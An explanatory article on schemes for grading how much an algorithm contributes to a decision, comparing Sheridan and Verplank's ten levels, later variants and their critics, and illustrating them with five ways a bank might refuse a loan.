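# Levels of automation: schemes for grading how much an algorithm contributes to a decision

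## What does it mean to grade an algorithm's part in a decision?

A level of automation is a position on an ordered scale that runs from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. Early scales came from engineers who worked on remote-controlled machinery. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out the best-known scale, which has ten levels. Engineers, lawyers and social scientists have since applied the idea to software that takes part in decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Some use categories instead of a scale. A scheme is any set of levels or categories with rules for assigning them. A coder is a person or language model that assigns a grade by following those rules. "Algorithm" covers anything from a one-line rule to a large trained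 model.

### The steps of a decision

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which models how people and machines share responsibility, divides a decision process into four stages: gathering information, analysing it to assess the situation, choosing an action from a limited set, and carrying out that action. For a loan, a person or a machine collects payslips and repayment history, estimates the chance that the applicant will repay, decides whether to approve the loan, and sends the letter.

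An algorithm can contribute to one stage of a decision and not the others. Software that sorts customers into segments, for example, often does only the analysis, and a person then chooses what to do with the result. The final action may depend on the person alone, the machine alone, or both, and coders have trouble with cases that involve both.

The four stages do not cover who keeps the process moving. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) instead divides the work among three roles: a moderator that supervises the process and moves it along, a generator that analyses data and builds feasible solutions, and a decider that makes the final choice. Each role can be wholly human or wholly automatic. If a bank's software determines which file an officer opens next and how long it stays open, the bank has automated much of the moderator's work, even if its officers make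 every choice themselves.

### Five ways to refuse a loan

Take a bank that lends to individuals, and an applicant with an uneven repayment history. The bank could organise the work in five ways.

| Set-up | What the software does | What the officer does | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Reads the file unaided and decides | No decision |
| B | Adds a credit score, an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay | Reads the file and the score, and decides | No decision |
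| C | Recommends refusal | Signs, or declines to sign | No decision |
| D | Refuses, subject to a 24-hour wait | May object within the 24 hours | The refusal takes effect |
| E | Refuses and sends the letter | Nothing | The refusal takes effect |

A recommendation is an output that names a particular action. The score in B is a number, so the officer has to decide what to do with it. But a bank that tells its officers to refuse everyone who scores under 600 has turned the score into a recommendation without changing the software.

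C and D differ in their default, meaning the outcome that follows if nobody acts (not a borrower's failure to repay). In both set-ups, the software picks refusal and the officer can prevent it. C has an approval requirement, so nothing happens until a person agrees. D has a veto window, so the software's choice takes effect unless a person stops it in time. If the officer is off sick for a week, every refusal waits in C but goes through in D.

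B and C are forms of decision support, in which a person should weigh the algorithm's output before deciding. E produces automated decisions, which take effect without a person having to contribute to the case. By that definition, D also produces automated decisions whenever the officer stays silent, though a bank might well prefer to call D a human-supervised process.

An override is a final decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of cases in which this happens. The rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose officers in C override two recommendations in every hundred. They may have read all the files and agreed with the software 98 times, or they may have read hardly any. A more useful measure is the software's influence, the share of cases whose outcome would have been different without it. With the same 2% override rate, the influence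 is zero if the officers would have reached all hundred outcomes unaided, and 30% if they would have reached only 70 of them.

Lenders do use software of this sort. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of industry respondents reported at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. The figure doesn't distinguish between set-ups, since a risk model can be used in B, C, D or E. Something like E seems to be rare for AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, surveyed firms about agents in 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), no more than 9% expected to use them for sensitive activities such as approving customer outcomes,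 even counting plans for the coming year.

### Capability and harm

The grade depends on what the bank does with the software's output, not on how good the software is. The same scoring model can be used at B or at E. A one-line rule that refuses everyone below a fixed income is enough for E, while the most accurate model on the market belongs in B if it only adds a number to the file. *Automation* (FAA, 2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that accomplishes by itself a function a human used to carry out. The definition doesn't include how well the function is performed.

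A bank is more likely to hand a decision to software it trusts, but trust and delegation are only loosely linked. DIGIT reported that among the 105 firms that answered the 2026 British survey's detailed questions on agents, 80% had deployed agents but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. Many of the firms that withheld broad autonomy could presumably have bought much the same models as those that granted it.

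A system's level of automation is also separate from how much harm its wrong decisions can do. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk, and *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues, 2024) compares that approach with levels of automation. The Act's risk classes are unacceptable (banned), high, limited and minimal. The paper's examples of minimal risk include spam filters, and its examples of high risk include medical devices. A spam filter hides messages without asking anybody, so it would rank near the top of almost any automation scale. A medical device may only show a doctor a measurement, in which case it would rank below the spam filter on automation despite its higher risk.

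*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), an earlier survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, asked firms about automated decision-making and, separately, about "materiality", a rating of each use case's impact. Firms rated 62% of their AI use cases as low materiality, 22% as medium and 16% as high. These ratings are based largely on the firm's perspective, using factors such as the money at stake, the number of customers and the effect on solvency. One wrongly refused loan barely affects the rating, however much it harms the applicant. A rating of harm therefore has to specify who is harmed, and a level of automation cannot replace that rating.

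The confusion affects design, because designers will aim for a high level if it sounds like praise. Calero Valdez and colleagues argue that the level should fit the context in which people use the system and help the person and machine perform well together.

### Levels and categories

A coder who uses ordered levels rather than unordered categories can say which of two systems is more automated, not just that they differ. But the order does not show how far apart the levels are. If A to E were levels 1 to 5, we could not assume that the step from C to D adds as much automation as the step from A to B, so an average level across all of a bank's systems would mean very little.

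*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with the AI assistant Claude, uses one of its scales to grade how far users hand over their actions. The grade is "none" when the assistant helps to clarify goals and the user keeps full control, and "mild" when the user asks for input but keeps the authority to decide. It is "moderate" when the user regularly delegates some significant decisions, and "severe" when the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

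The coding instructions of the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) combine the two approaches. A coder assigns a numbered level of exposure and also chooses the mechanism through which automation reaches the core of a task, from a list that includes scoring, planning and control, physical execution and rule-based workflow. Even a system that only assists, at exposure level 1, can belong to a definite category. According to the instructions, the most important distinction is between automation that executes an existing procedure and automation that selects or updates the procedure to suit objectives and constraints. The credit score in B counts as scoring. E is harder to classify because a coder could take its core output to be either an assessment of the applicant, which is scoring, or the correct completion of a series of steps ending in a letter, which is rule-based workflow.

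A scheme can also sort decisions into categories before grading them by level. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) first classifies the decision-maker as human or AI, then grades how much the other party contributes, which gives 20 types of authority in all. A and B fall on the human side, and so does C if a signature counts as a decision. E falls on the AI side, at the last level, where the human contributes nothing. D is harder to place because the officer could have objected and did not, and the coder has to settle who decides in such a case before any of the levels can be used.

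### Reliability and validity

When two coders grade D differently, the problem is reliability, the extent to which different coders give the same system the same grade. Validity is the extent to which a grade describes the algorithm's real part in the decision. A grade can have high reliability and low validity. For example, ten coders might read the bank's manual for C and all record that the officer decides, even though the officer signs every refusal without opening the file.

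Researchers measure reliability with agreement statistics, many of which correct for agreement by chance. Validity is harder to measure because the grade has to be compared with something outside the scheme, such as a log of how long each file stayed open, or an experiment in which some files reach the officer without a recommendation. If coders give D different grades, and the scheme allows only one right answer, then some of them are wrong, so poor reliability limits how valid the grades can be. But reliable grades aren't necessarily valid. Coders would agree closely under a scheme based only on whether the form has a box for a signature, even though the box doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed to the decision.

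Two careful people at a bank that ran E could have answered the 2026 British survey differently, supposing that the software counted as an agent. As DIGIT describes the answers, firms reported agents that support decisions; agents that execute actions within predefined rules; agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions; and agents with broad autonomy, which initiate and execute actions with limited human involvement at the time. E may well follow predefined rules, but it also starts and finishes a refusal with no human involvement, so it could fit the second or the fourth description. The order of the answers is also doubtful, because an agent that needs approval for certain actions may do less on its own than one that follows fixed rules and never needs approval.

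### Who uses the grades

Engineers use grades to divide work between people and machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed theirs as a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They argued that this choice matters because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. At the bank, an engineer might fully automate the collection of payslips and leave the choice to the officer. The engineer would then have to ask what the officer will miss by no longer collecting the payslips. A rough grade is often enough for this purpose, since the engineer can test the design afterwards.

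Regulators need a sharper line because they use grades to decide who a duty applies to. If a law protects people refused by a machine alone, it covers the applicant in E but not the applicant in B. That gives a bank running E a reason to add a signature and call the result C. The line also matters more as firms move from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, a shift that the FCA's *The Mills Review* (2026) describes. The review expects the risks to shift too, from harm within a single firm towards harm across the whole financial system.

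*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might gradually lose control of their institutions, proposes tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. To do that, someone has to grade the decisions first, and existing surveys count other things. In 2024, the Bank of England and FCA found some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of AI use cases and fully autonomous decision-making in 2%. In 2026, 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents, and one firm could report several kinds of agent. Because the two surveys counted different things, the matching 2% figures are not evidence that nothing had changed. Neither figure measures the share of decisions that are automated. Suppose a bank has ten AI systems, nine of which draft internal memos while the tenth fully automates decisions on 5,000 loan applications a month. All of the bank's loan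 refusals would then be fully automated, but only a tenth of its AI use cases would be.

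## How do Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels work?

In the late 1970s, divers, crewed submersibles and teleoperators did the work on the sea bed. Teleoperators are vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Divers were already working near their depth limit, and going deeper risked their lives. Teleoperators could go deeper, but they were clumsy, and murky water and delayed signals made them harder to control. A robot that needed no operator would have avoided these problems, but nobody knew how to build one.

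Sheridan and Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), therefore looked for ways to automate part of the work. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank's report made two proposals. The first was levels of automation, which would bring some of the benefits of a fully autonomous machine without requiring one. The second was supervisory control, in which a person would give tasks to a machine and then monitor it.

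An experimental arm at the same MIT laboratory helps show what they had in mind. An operator could program it to grip a nut, turn it half a revolution and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm turned it again. Once the arm was programmed, the operator could remove any nut by placing the arm on it and pressing a button, and could take back control at any time. But a designer still had to decide whether the operator or the machine would choose the nut, and whether the arm should wait for permission before turning it.

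### The table of 1978 and the list of 2000

The original table filled three pages, with a description of each level and separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does. Sheridan and Verplank built the columns from a few functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues published a version with one line for each level, which most later work reproduces. The table below paraphrases the two versions side by side, leaving out the human's requests for options.

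| Level | Human's part (1978) | Computer's part (1978) | One-line version (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets options, selects, starts | None until the human hands over the job | Computer offers no assistance |
| 2 | Selects, starts | Gets options | Computer offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Selects, starts; need not follow the suggestion | Gets options, suggests one | Computer narrows the choice to a few |
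| 4 | Approves, starts | Gets options, selects | Computer suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Approves | Gets options, selects, starts if the human approves | Computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Can stop the action in time | Gets options, selects, gives notice, starts | Human has a restricted time to veto |
| 7 | None | Gets options, selects, starts, always tells | Computer acts, then necessarily informs the human |
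| 8 | Can ask what happened | Gets options, selects, starts, tells if asked | Computer informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | None | Gets options, selects, starts, tells if it decides to | Computer informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | None | Decides whether to act at all; if so, does everything, and tells if it decides to | Computer decides everything and ignores the human |

In the nut example, a level 2 computer would list the nuts within reach and leave the operator to pick one and start the arm. At level 4 it would pick the nut, and the operator would decide whether to start the arm. At level 5 it would pick a nut, wait for permission, and then turn the nut itself. At level 6 it would announce its choice and go ahead unless the operator stopped it, so the default changes from waiting to acting. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the arm would do the same work, and only the computer's reporting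 to the operator would differ. At level 10 the computer would also decide whether any nut needed removing.

The one-line version is easier to remember, but Johnson and colleagues point out that it describes only the computer, while the original also had a column for the human. Arrows between the columns showed which functions depended on which and who could prompt whom. Only the human could request options, and only the computer could report to the human, which implies that the human starts the activity and monitors it.

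The shortening also changed what some of the levels mean. A computer that suggests one action, which the human is free to ignore, is at level 3 in the 1978 table and level 4 in the 2000 list. Level 1 originally allowed the human to make the decision and then have a computer carry it out, but in the 2000 list the human works with no assistance. Level 10 originally let the computer decide whether the job should be done at all, and the 2000 list broadens this to deciding everything. At level 6, notice "in plenty of time" became a restricted time for a veto. A coder who reports a level by number therefore has to say which version it comes from.

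Other versions of the scale also circulate. An article for air traffic controllers on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, has the computer suggest "many" alternatives at level 2, where Parasuraman and colleagues have it offer a complete set. Many alternatives may still leave out the best option, which a complete set would include. The same article places decision support tools at levels 2 to 5, so the term covers both a computer that lists options and one that acts as soon as somebody agrees.

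Perhaps the most serious omission from later versions of Sheridan and Verplank's table was its title, which limited the levels to decision-making "for a single elemental decisive step". A footnote also allowed for variations beyond the ten levels, and Sheridan later said he was surprised at how seriously people had taken the published descriptions, in a remark quoted by Johnson and colleagues. Later researchers applied the levels to whole systems and teams. The size of the step matters because almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task. Johnson and colleagues give the example of driverless cars that were fully autonomous at following a road with no traffic but only semi-autonomous at a race through city streets, which they failed to complete. A bank's software could likewise be at level 1 for refusing loans and at level 9 for choosing which applicants have to send more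 payslips.

### Four functions, each with its own level

Besides shortening the list, Parasuraman and colleagues divided a system's work into four functions (the four stages of a decision described earlier) and gave each its own level of automation.

At a low level of automation in information acquisition, a machine might point a sensor where a person tells it to. At a higher level, it highlights some of the incoming data. At a still higher level, it filters the data, and the person never sees what it leaves out.

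A simple form of information analysis extends a trend into the future, as when a display shows where an aircraft will be in a minute. A more automated form combines several inputs into a single value, such as a credit score.

The ten levels apply most directly to decision selection. Parasuraman and colleagues illustrate action implementation with photocopiers, which can do none, some or all of the sorting and stapling for the user.

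The result is a profile instead of a single number, which would have to ignore most of the differences between functions or average them. A weather service that collects and processes large amounts of data but leaves people to decide whether to sail might be high on acquisition and analysis and low on the other two functions. A machine tool that cuts whatever shape its operator specifies might be low on everything except implementation.

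Parasuraman and colleagues meant designers to use the model in steps. A designer first picks the functions to automate and a provisional level for each, then considers how this would affect people's workload, their grasp of the situation, their tendency to trust the machine too much, and their skills. Next, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be, and adjusts the levels. Two designers can start from different levels because the later steps can correct a poor first guess, but someone grading an existing system has no such steps.

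Coders also get less help with acquisition and analysis. The ten descriptions cover choosing and acting, but the paper gives only examples for the other two functions, so coders may not be able to justify ratings more precise than "high" or "low" for them.

Johnson and colleagues also dispute that the levels form an order, and they object that four separate levels still leave out how the person and the machine depend on each other. They worked through a variant of level 6 and listed what each side needs from the other. The human who approves an action needs to know the reasoning behind it and how confident the computer is. Two banks might both run set-up C, in which the software recommends refusal and an officer signs. They would have the same profile even if one showed its officers the reasons for each recommendation and the other showed only the word "refuse", which gives officers little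 basis for judging the recommendation.

### Endsley and Kaber's roles

Another alternative to a single number is to define each level by who fills which role. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, used four roles: monitoring displays to see what state the system is in, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. At each level, the human, the computer or both fill each role.

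| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
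| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The roles resemble the functions of the 2000 model, but Endsley and Kaber have no separate role for analysis, and they split the choice into generating options and selecting one. They still give each system a single number, although a reader who knows the table can use the number to look up the roles.

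Kaber and Endsley were concerned with what happens to people when automation takes over their work, a problem they had described in an earlier paper, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997). People who only supervise a machine tend to miss changes, trust the machine too much and lose the skills they need when it fails. One of their examples is an airliner that crashed at Detroit in 1987. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly for take-off, and the automatic warning they relied on did not work.

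Kaber and Endsley tested whether the intermediate levels helped by having 30 university students play a simulation in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for any that reached the centre, and there were always too many to eliminate. In some trials the automation failed three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In others the researchers froze the screen and asked the student what was happening.

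The students dealt with more boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped only to carry out their plans, than under manual control or at levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, where human and computer generated the options together. Performance on the other measure, the number of boxes that reached the centre, was worst under manual control, and the number fell as automation rose. In the 1999 paper, Endsley and Kaber reported that performance was significantly worse when human and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. When the computer selected the option, people had less work to do and understood the situation better, but performance improved only slightly. Taking people out of implementation also made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed.

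A loan officer has hours or days to decide, while the students had seconds, so the rankings may not apply to a bank. But the effect of automation in the experiment depended on which role the computer took, so there is good reason to record the roles as well as the level.

### Grading the five loan set-ups

The table below lists the 1978 level of each of the five set-ups from the loan example, followed by its profile under the 2000 model. The choice column uses the one-line list. "Unknown" means the description of the set-up doesn't give enough information to tell.

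| Set-up | 1978 level | Gathering | Analysis | Choice | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: officer decides unaided | 1 | None | None | 1 | None |
| B: software adds a credit score | 1 or 2 | Unknown | High | 1 or 2 | Unknown |
| C: software recommends, officer signs | 3, 4 or 5 | Unknown | Unknown | 4 or 5 | Unknown |
| D: refusal takes effect after 24 hours | 6 | Unknown | Unknown | 6 | High |
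| E: software refuses and sends the letter | 7, 8 or 9 | Unknown | Unknown | 7 to 10 | High |

Only A is easy to place. B is hard to place on the 1978 scale because that table has no analysis function. The software doesn't get the options, since the officer already knows that the bank can approve or refuse, and it doesn't suggest one. Strictly, B belongs at level 1 with A, even though the score may sway every decision the officer makes. A coder who finds that absurd will move B up to level 2, but that description fits no better. The profile handles B well because it can show that the analysis is highly automated but the choice is not. If the bank then tells its officers to refuse everyone who scores below 600, the choice moves up to level 4 or 5.

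C's grade depends on details that a bank's manual may not mention. If the officer can choose freely and treat the recommendation as one opinion among several, the 1978 level is 3. If the software selects refusal and the officer approves it and sends the letter, the level is 4. If the officer's signature causes the software to send the letter, the level is 5. Levels 4 and 5 differ here in who sends the letter, while the officer has the same power over the outcome in both. This difference affects the grade for choice because the one-line descriptions from level 5 upwards mix choosing with acting, so the profile counts the letter twice even though it was supposed to keep the functions separate.

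D matches level 6 almost word for word, as long as the officer has time to object. An officer with 200 refusals to check in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. The 24-hour window in the manual doesn't determine whether two minutes is "plenty of time", so a coder has to decide. If the officer never receives the notices, nobody can stop a refusal in time, and D is working at level 7 or higher.

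To grade E, a coder has to guess who learns of the refusal. E is at level 7 if the software always reports its refusals to the officer, level 8 if officers have to look them up, and level 9 if the software reports only the cases it selects. The operator was the only human in the original undersea setting, but a loan involves at least two, and the applicant always gets a letter. A coder who takes "the human" to mean the applicant will therefore put E at level 7 whatever the bank's staff know. Level 10 fits E poorly under the 1978 wording, because the software acts only when somebody applies, but under the 2000 wording it is a reasonable grade for software that nobody watches.

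The analysis column is mostly unknown because the descriptions of C, D and E don't specify how the software arrives at a refusal. Only A's description shows who collects the payslips, since the software does nothing there. A bank could fill these gaps in an afternoon. A coder with only a published summary would have to leave them blank or guess, and two coders could easily guess differently.

In Endsley and Kaber's table, each of four roles has three possible holders, which makes 81 combinations, but the taxonomy names only ten. If the software in B counts as sharing the monitoring and the officer does everything else, no level fits. If the software also sends out the letters once the officer has decided, B becomes "batch processing". It isn't "decision support", because at that level the computer helps to generate the options. C fits level 6 if the officer and the software share both the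 generating and the selecting and the software sends the letter. D is at level 9, since the officer only monitors. E is at level 10, but if a manager looks over the refusals every week, a coder might say that human and computer share the monitoring, which would put E at level 9 with D. The taxonomy has no role for approving or vetoing, so it can't distinguish an officer who could stop a refusal from a manager who reads about it afterwards.

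### From undersea arms to cars

The best-known levels today are probably those for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published its standard J3016 in 2014, with six levels numbered from 0, where the driver does all the driving. At level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver has to take over when alerted. A level 4 car can reach safety without the driver's help in the conditions it is built for, and a level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. These definitions suit continuous control, where a person or machine must always be steering and control can pass between them mid-journey. The 1978 table, which has a single decisive step, is better suited to loan decisions because they are made one at a time. Suppose a bank's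 software refuses 95 of every hundred applicants by itself and passes the other five to an officer. The software hands cases to a person, as a level 3 car does, but the officer can deal with them days later and has no control over the 95 refusals. The bank is using E for most applicants and something like B for the rest, so a single level would not describe the whole system.

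## Do the levels form a single scale?

A bank that compares dozens of systems would rather have one number per system than four. The obvious way to get that number is to average the system's levels on the four functions in the 2000 model.

Suppose a coder grades each function from 1 to 10. At bank X, software collects the documents and assesses the applicant with hardly any human input, and an officer makes the choice and sends the letter, so the profile is (9, 9, 1, 1). At bank Y, people and software share every function, and the software carries out its own choice once an officer approves it, so the profile is (5, 5, 5, 5). Both profiles average 5, but the officer at X decides every case, while the officer at Y may do no more than click "approve".

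Even the tie depends on using a plain average. A plain average gives the four functions equal weight, which nothing in the scheme justifies. It also assumes equal steps between levels, although the scheme fixes only their order. A coder could square all the level numbers, or take their square roots, without losing any information in the scheme.

| Way of combining the four levels | Bank X (9, 9, 1, 1) | Bank Y (5, 5, 5, 5) | More automated |
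|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Gathering and analysis count four times as much | 7.4 | 5 | X |
| Choosing and carrying out count four times as much | 2.6 | 5 | Y |
| Average of the squares | 41 | 25 | X |
| Average of the square roots | 2 | 2.24 | Y |

One system still ranks above another, whatever the weights and numbering, if it is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. X and Y don't meet this condition, and neither would most pairs of profiles picked at random. The chance that one random profile is at least as high as another on a single ten-level function is 0.55, so the chance for all four functions is 0.55⁴, or about 9%. Either profile could be the higher one, so about 18% of random pairs have a definite order. The share is probably higher among real systems, because a bank that automates the choice has usually automated the analysis too.

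### What a higher degree of automation predicts

A rough scale might still be useful if a system's position on it predicted the system's effects. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, combine stages and levels into a "degree of automation" (DOA). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the main prediction in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). A higher degree should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but make things worse when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

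Three of them had tested the prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems within each experiment by counting both a higher level and a later stage as more automation. They declined to rank a high level at an early stage against a low level at a later stage, because that would require measuring the distances between levels, which they doubted anyone could do. None of the 18 experiments contained such a pair, so we can't tell from the results whether X or Y is more automated, or which of them would cope better with a breakdown.

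For each experiment, the team compared the systems' ranking by degree of automation with their ranking by each outcome, treating systems as tied when the difference was not statistically significant. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
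| Performance after it breaks down and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | 0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is the best supported of these results. The workload average combines experiments that disagree. In six experiments workload clearly fell as automation rose, in two it clearly rose, and in four it showed no relation to automation.

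The team then looked separately at six experiments in which automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Tau rose to 0.68 for normal performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team suggested that people who choose the action themselves stay better prepared to take over. This is plausible, but they looked for this boundary after seeing the main results, and at least two of the six experiments didn't measure performance after a breakdown.

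A later experiment suggests the same conclusion. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the student to judge whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students with the highlighting software resolved the missed conflicts faster than students whose software normally resolved conflicts for them.

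The line between analysing and choosing therefore matters for how people cope with failure, at least in the laboratory. But a scale that predicts how well a person takes over can still rank systems wrongly by their influence on a decision. Under the 2014 ranking rules, software that only prints and posts refusal letters is more automated than software that only produces credit scores, provided both work at the same level, because posting comes at a later stage than analysis. Yet of the two, only the credit scores can affect who gets a loan.

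### The nuclear control rooms

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning re-examined four studies in nuclear power plant simulators to see whether the levels worked in a more realistic setting. They presented the results in 2018 under the title "Apostasy".

For a 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six realistic scenarios and classified how automated each one was. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) tried to check those classifications against technical records of how many automatic devices each scenario involved, how long each type was active, and which steps operators had taken over by hand. They subtracted manual work from automatic activity, using counts, durations and combinations of the two, and also tried separate indexes for different types of device. No formula reproduced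 the experts' classification, and by choosing among formulas Jamieson and Skraaning could give a scenario almost any level. The original researchers had deliberately let automation vary along with the rest of the scenario to keep the work realistic, which made the two hard to separate afterwards. A coder grading a working bank has the same difficulty, because banks don't hold their caseloads constant while they change their software.

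In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers identified 17 moments when operators had probably lost track of what the plant was doing. After experts analysed these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

The other two studies, both reported in 2002, varied the automation of operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions that operators follow. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but showed no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The test statistic, F(2,10) = 6.80, implies a very small sample, so the study is only weak evidence that automation had no other effects. The slides describe the participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

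The second became the centre of the dispute. Licensed crews used a manual version of the procedures and three increasingly automated ones. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reported that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. They didn't find the expected effects on workload or performance after a failure.

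Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, and some of their objections are strong. Crews had to handle a plant valve that would not close, while the procedure software, whose level of automation varied, kept working. Working software might well help crews handle a plant fault, but the result doesn't show what happens when the software itself fails. The study also didn't measure routine performance, which is half of the predicted trade-off. With eight crews in each condition, it could easily have missed a real difference.

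Wickens and colleagues also disputed the measure of situation awareness. It relied on asking operators which plant readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Finally, the operators reported more trouble staying in touch with the process as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

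The nuclear experiment doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, but the meta-analysis offers little support for it among professionals. Only four of its 18 experiments used people other than students, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. When the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance among airline pilots and worse performance among military staff doing a task outside their expertise. It made no difference for air traffic controllers or a second military group. Three of the four experiments measured situation awareness, and none found an effect. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open for real workplaces, and none of the studies in this exchange tested loan officers.

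### Should designers keep the levels?

The argument about evidence grew out of one about whether the levels are useful. David Kaber, whose experiments with Endsley helped establish the levels, opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* with an article on the levels' weaknesses. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he noted complaints that levels don't identify who is responsible for an outcome and don't address the right design question. Jamieson and Skraaning add that inconsistent results across experiments worried Kaber. He also suspected that models of how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

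Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep the levels and repair them, arguing that they are handy and that human factors has nothing better to give designers. Kaber proposed making the levels more detailed and supporting them with observations of how people respond to each. Kaber again called for such descriptive accounts in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), and offered a more detailed version of the driving levels as an example.

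Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that detail will help if the concept is faulty. They cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had written policies around a simple hierarchy of levels and then dropped the hierarchy. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, and the combinations don't form a single scale. A technical group of drilling engineers spent five or six meetings on the levels. When its speaker then asked a 2014 workshop whether anyone found the idea useful, nobody said yes.

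Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They hold that people and machines often do joint work, which a scheme can't divide into a human share and a machine share. For example, a bank's software might detect that a month of payslips is missing. The officer phones the applicant, learns about a period of parental leave and enters it, and the software recalculates the score. Neither could have produced this analysis alone. A coder could record "shared" or level 5, but that grade would equally fit a bank where the officer and the software assess the file separately and never exchange information.

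Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the levels as a simplification and argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about design. NASA teaching slides on the model reduce its four stages to two. They also propose making the automation's workings visible to its users to remedy poor responses to failure. A designer deciding whether software should assess a situation or also choose the action may need no more than the two-stage version. Johnson and colleagues' objection still applies to the coder, who has to describe an existing arrangement and can't simplify it first.

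Sheridan had already expressed surprise at how seriously people took the level descriptions, and argued in the special issue that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective" (quoted in EE World). Sheridan expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

### Control as a second dimension

All these versions of the scale assume that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this assumption and treats human control and computer automation as two separate dimensions, each of which can be high or low.

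| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | Shneiderman's usual goal for complex tasks |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers |

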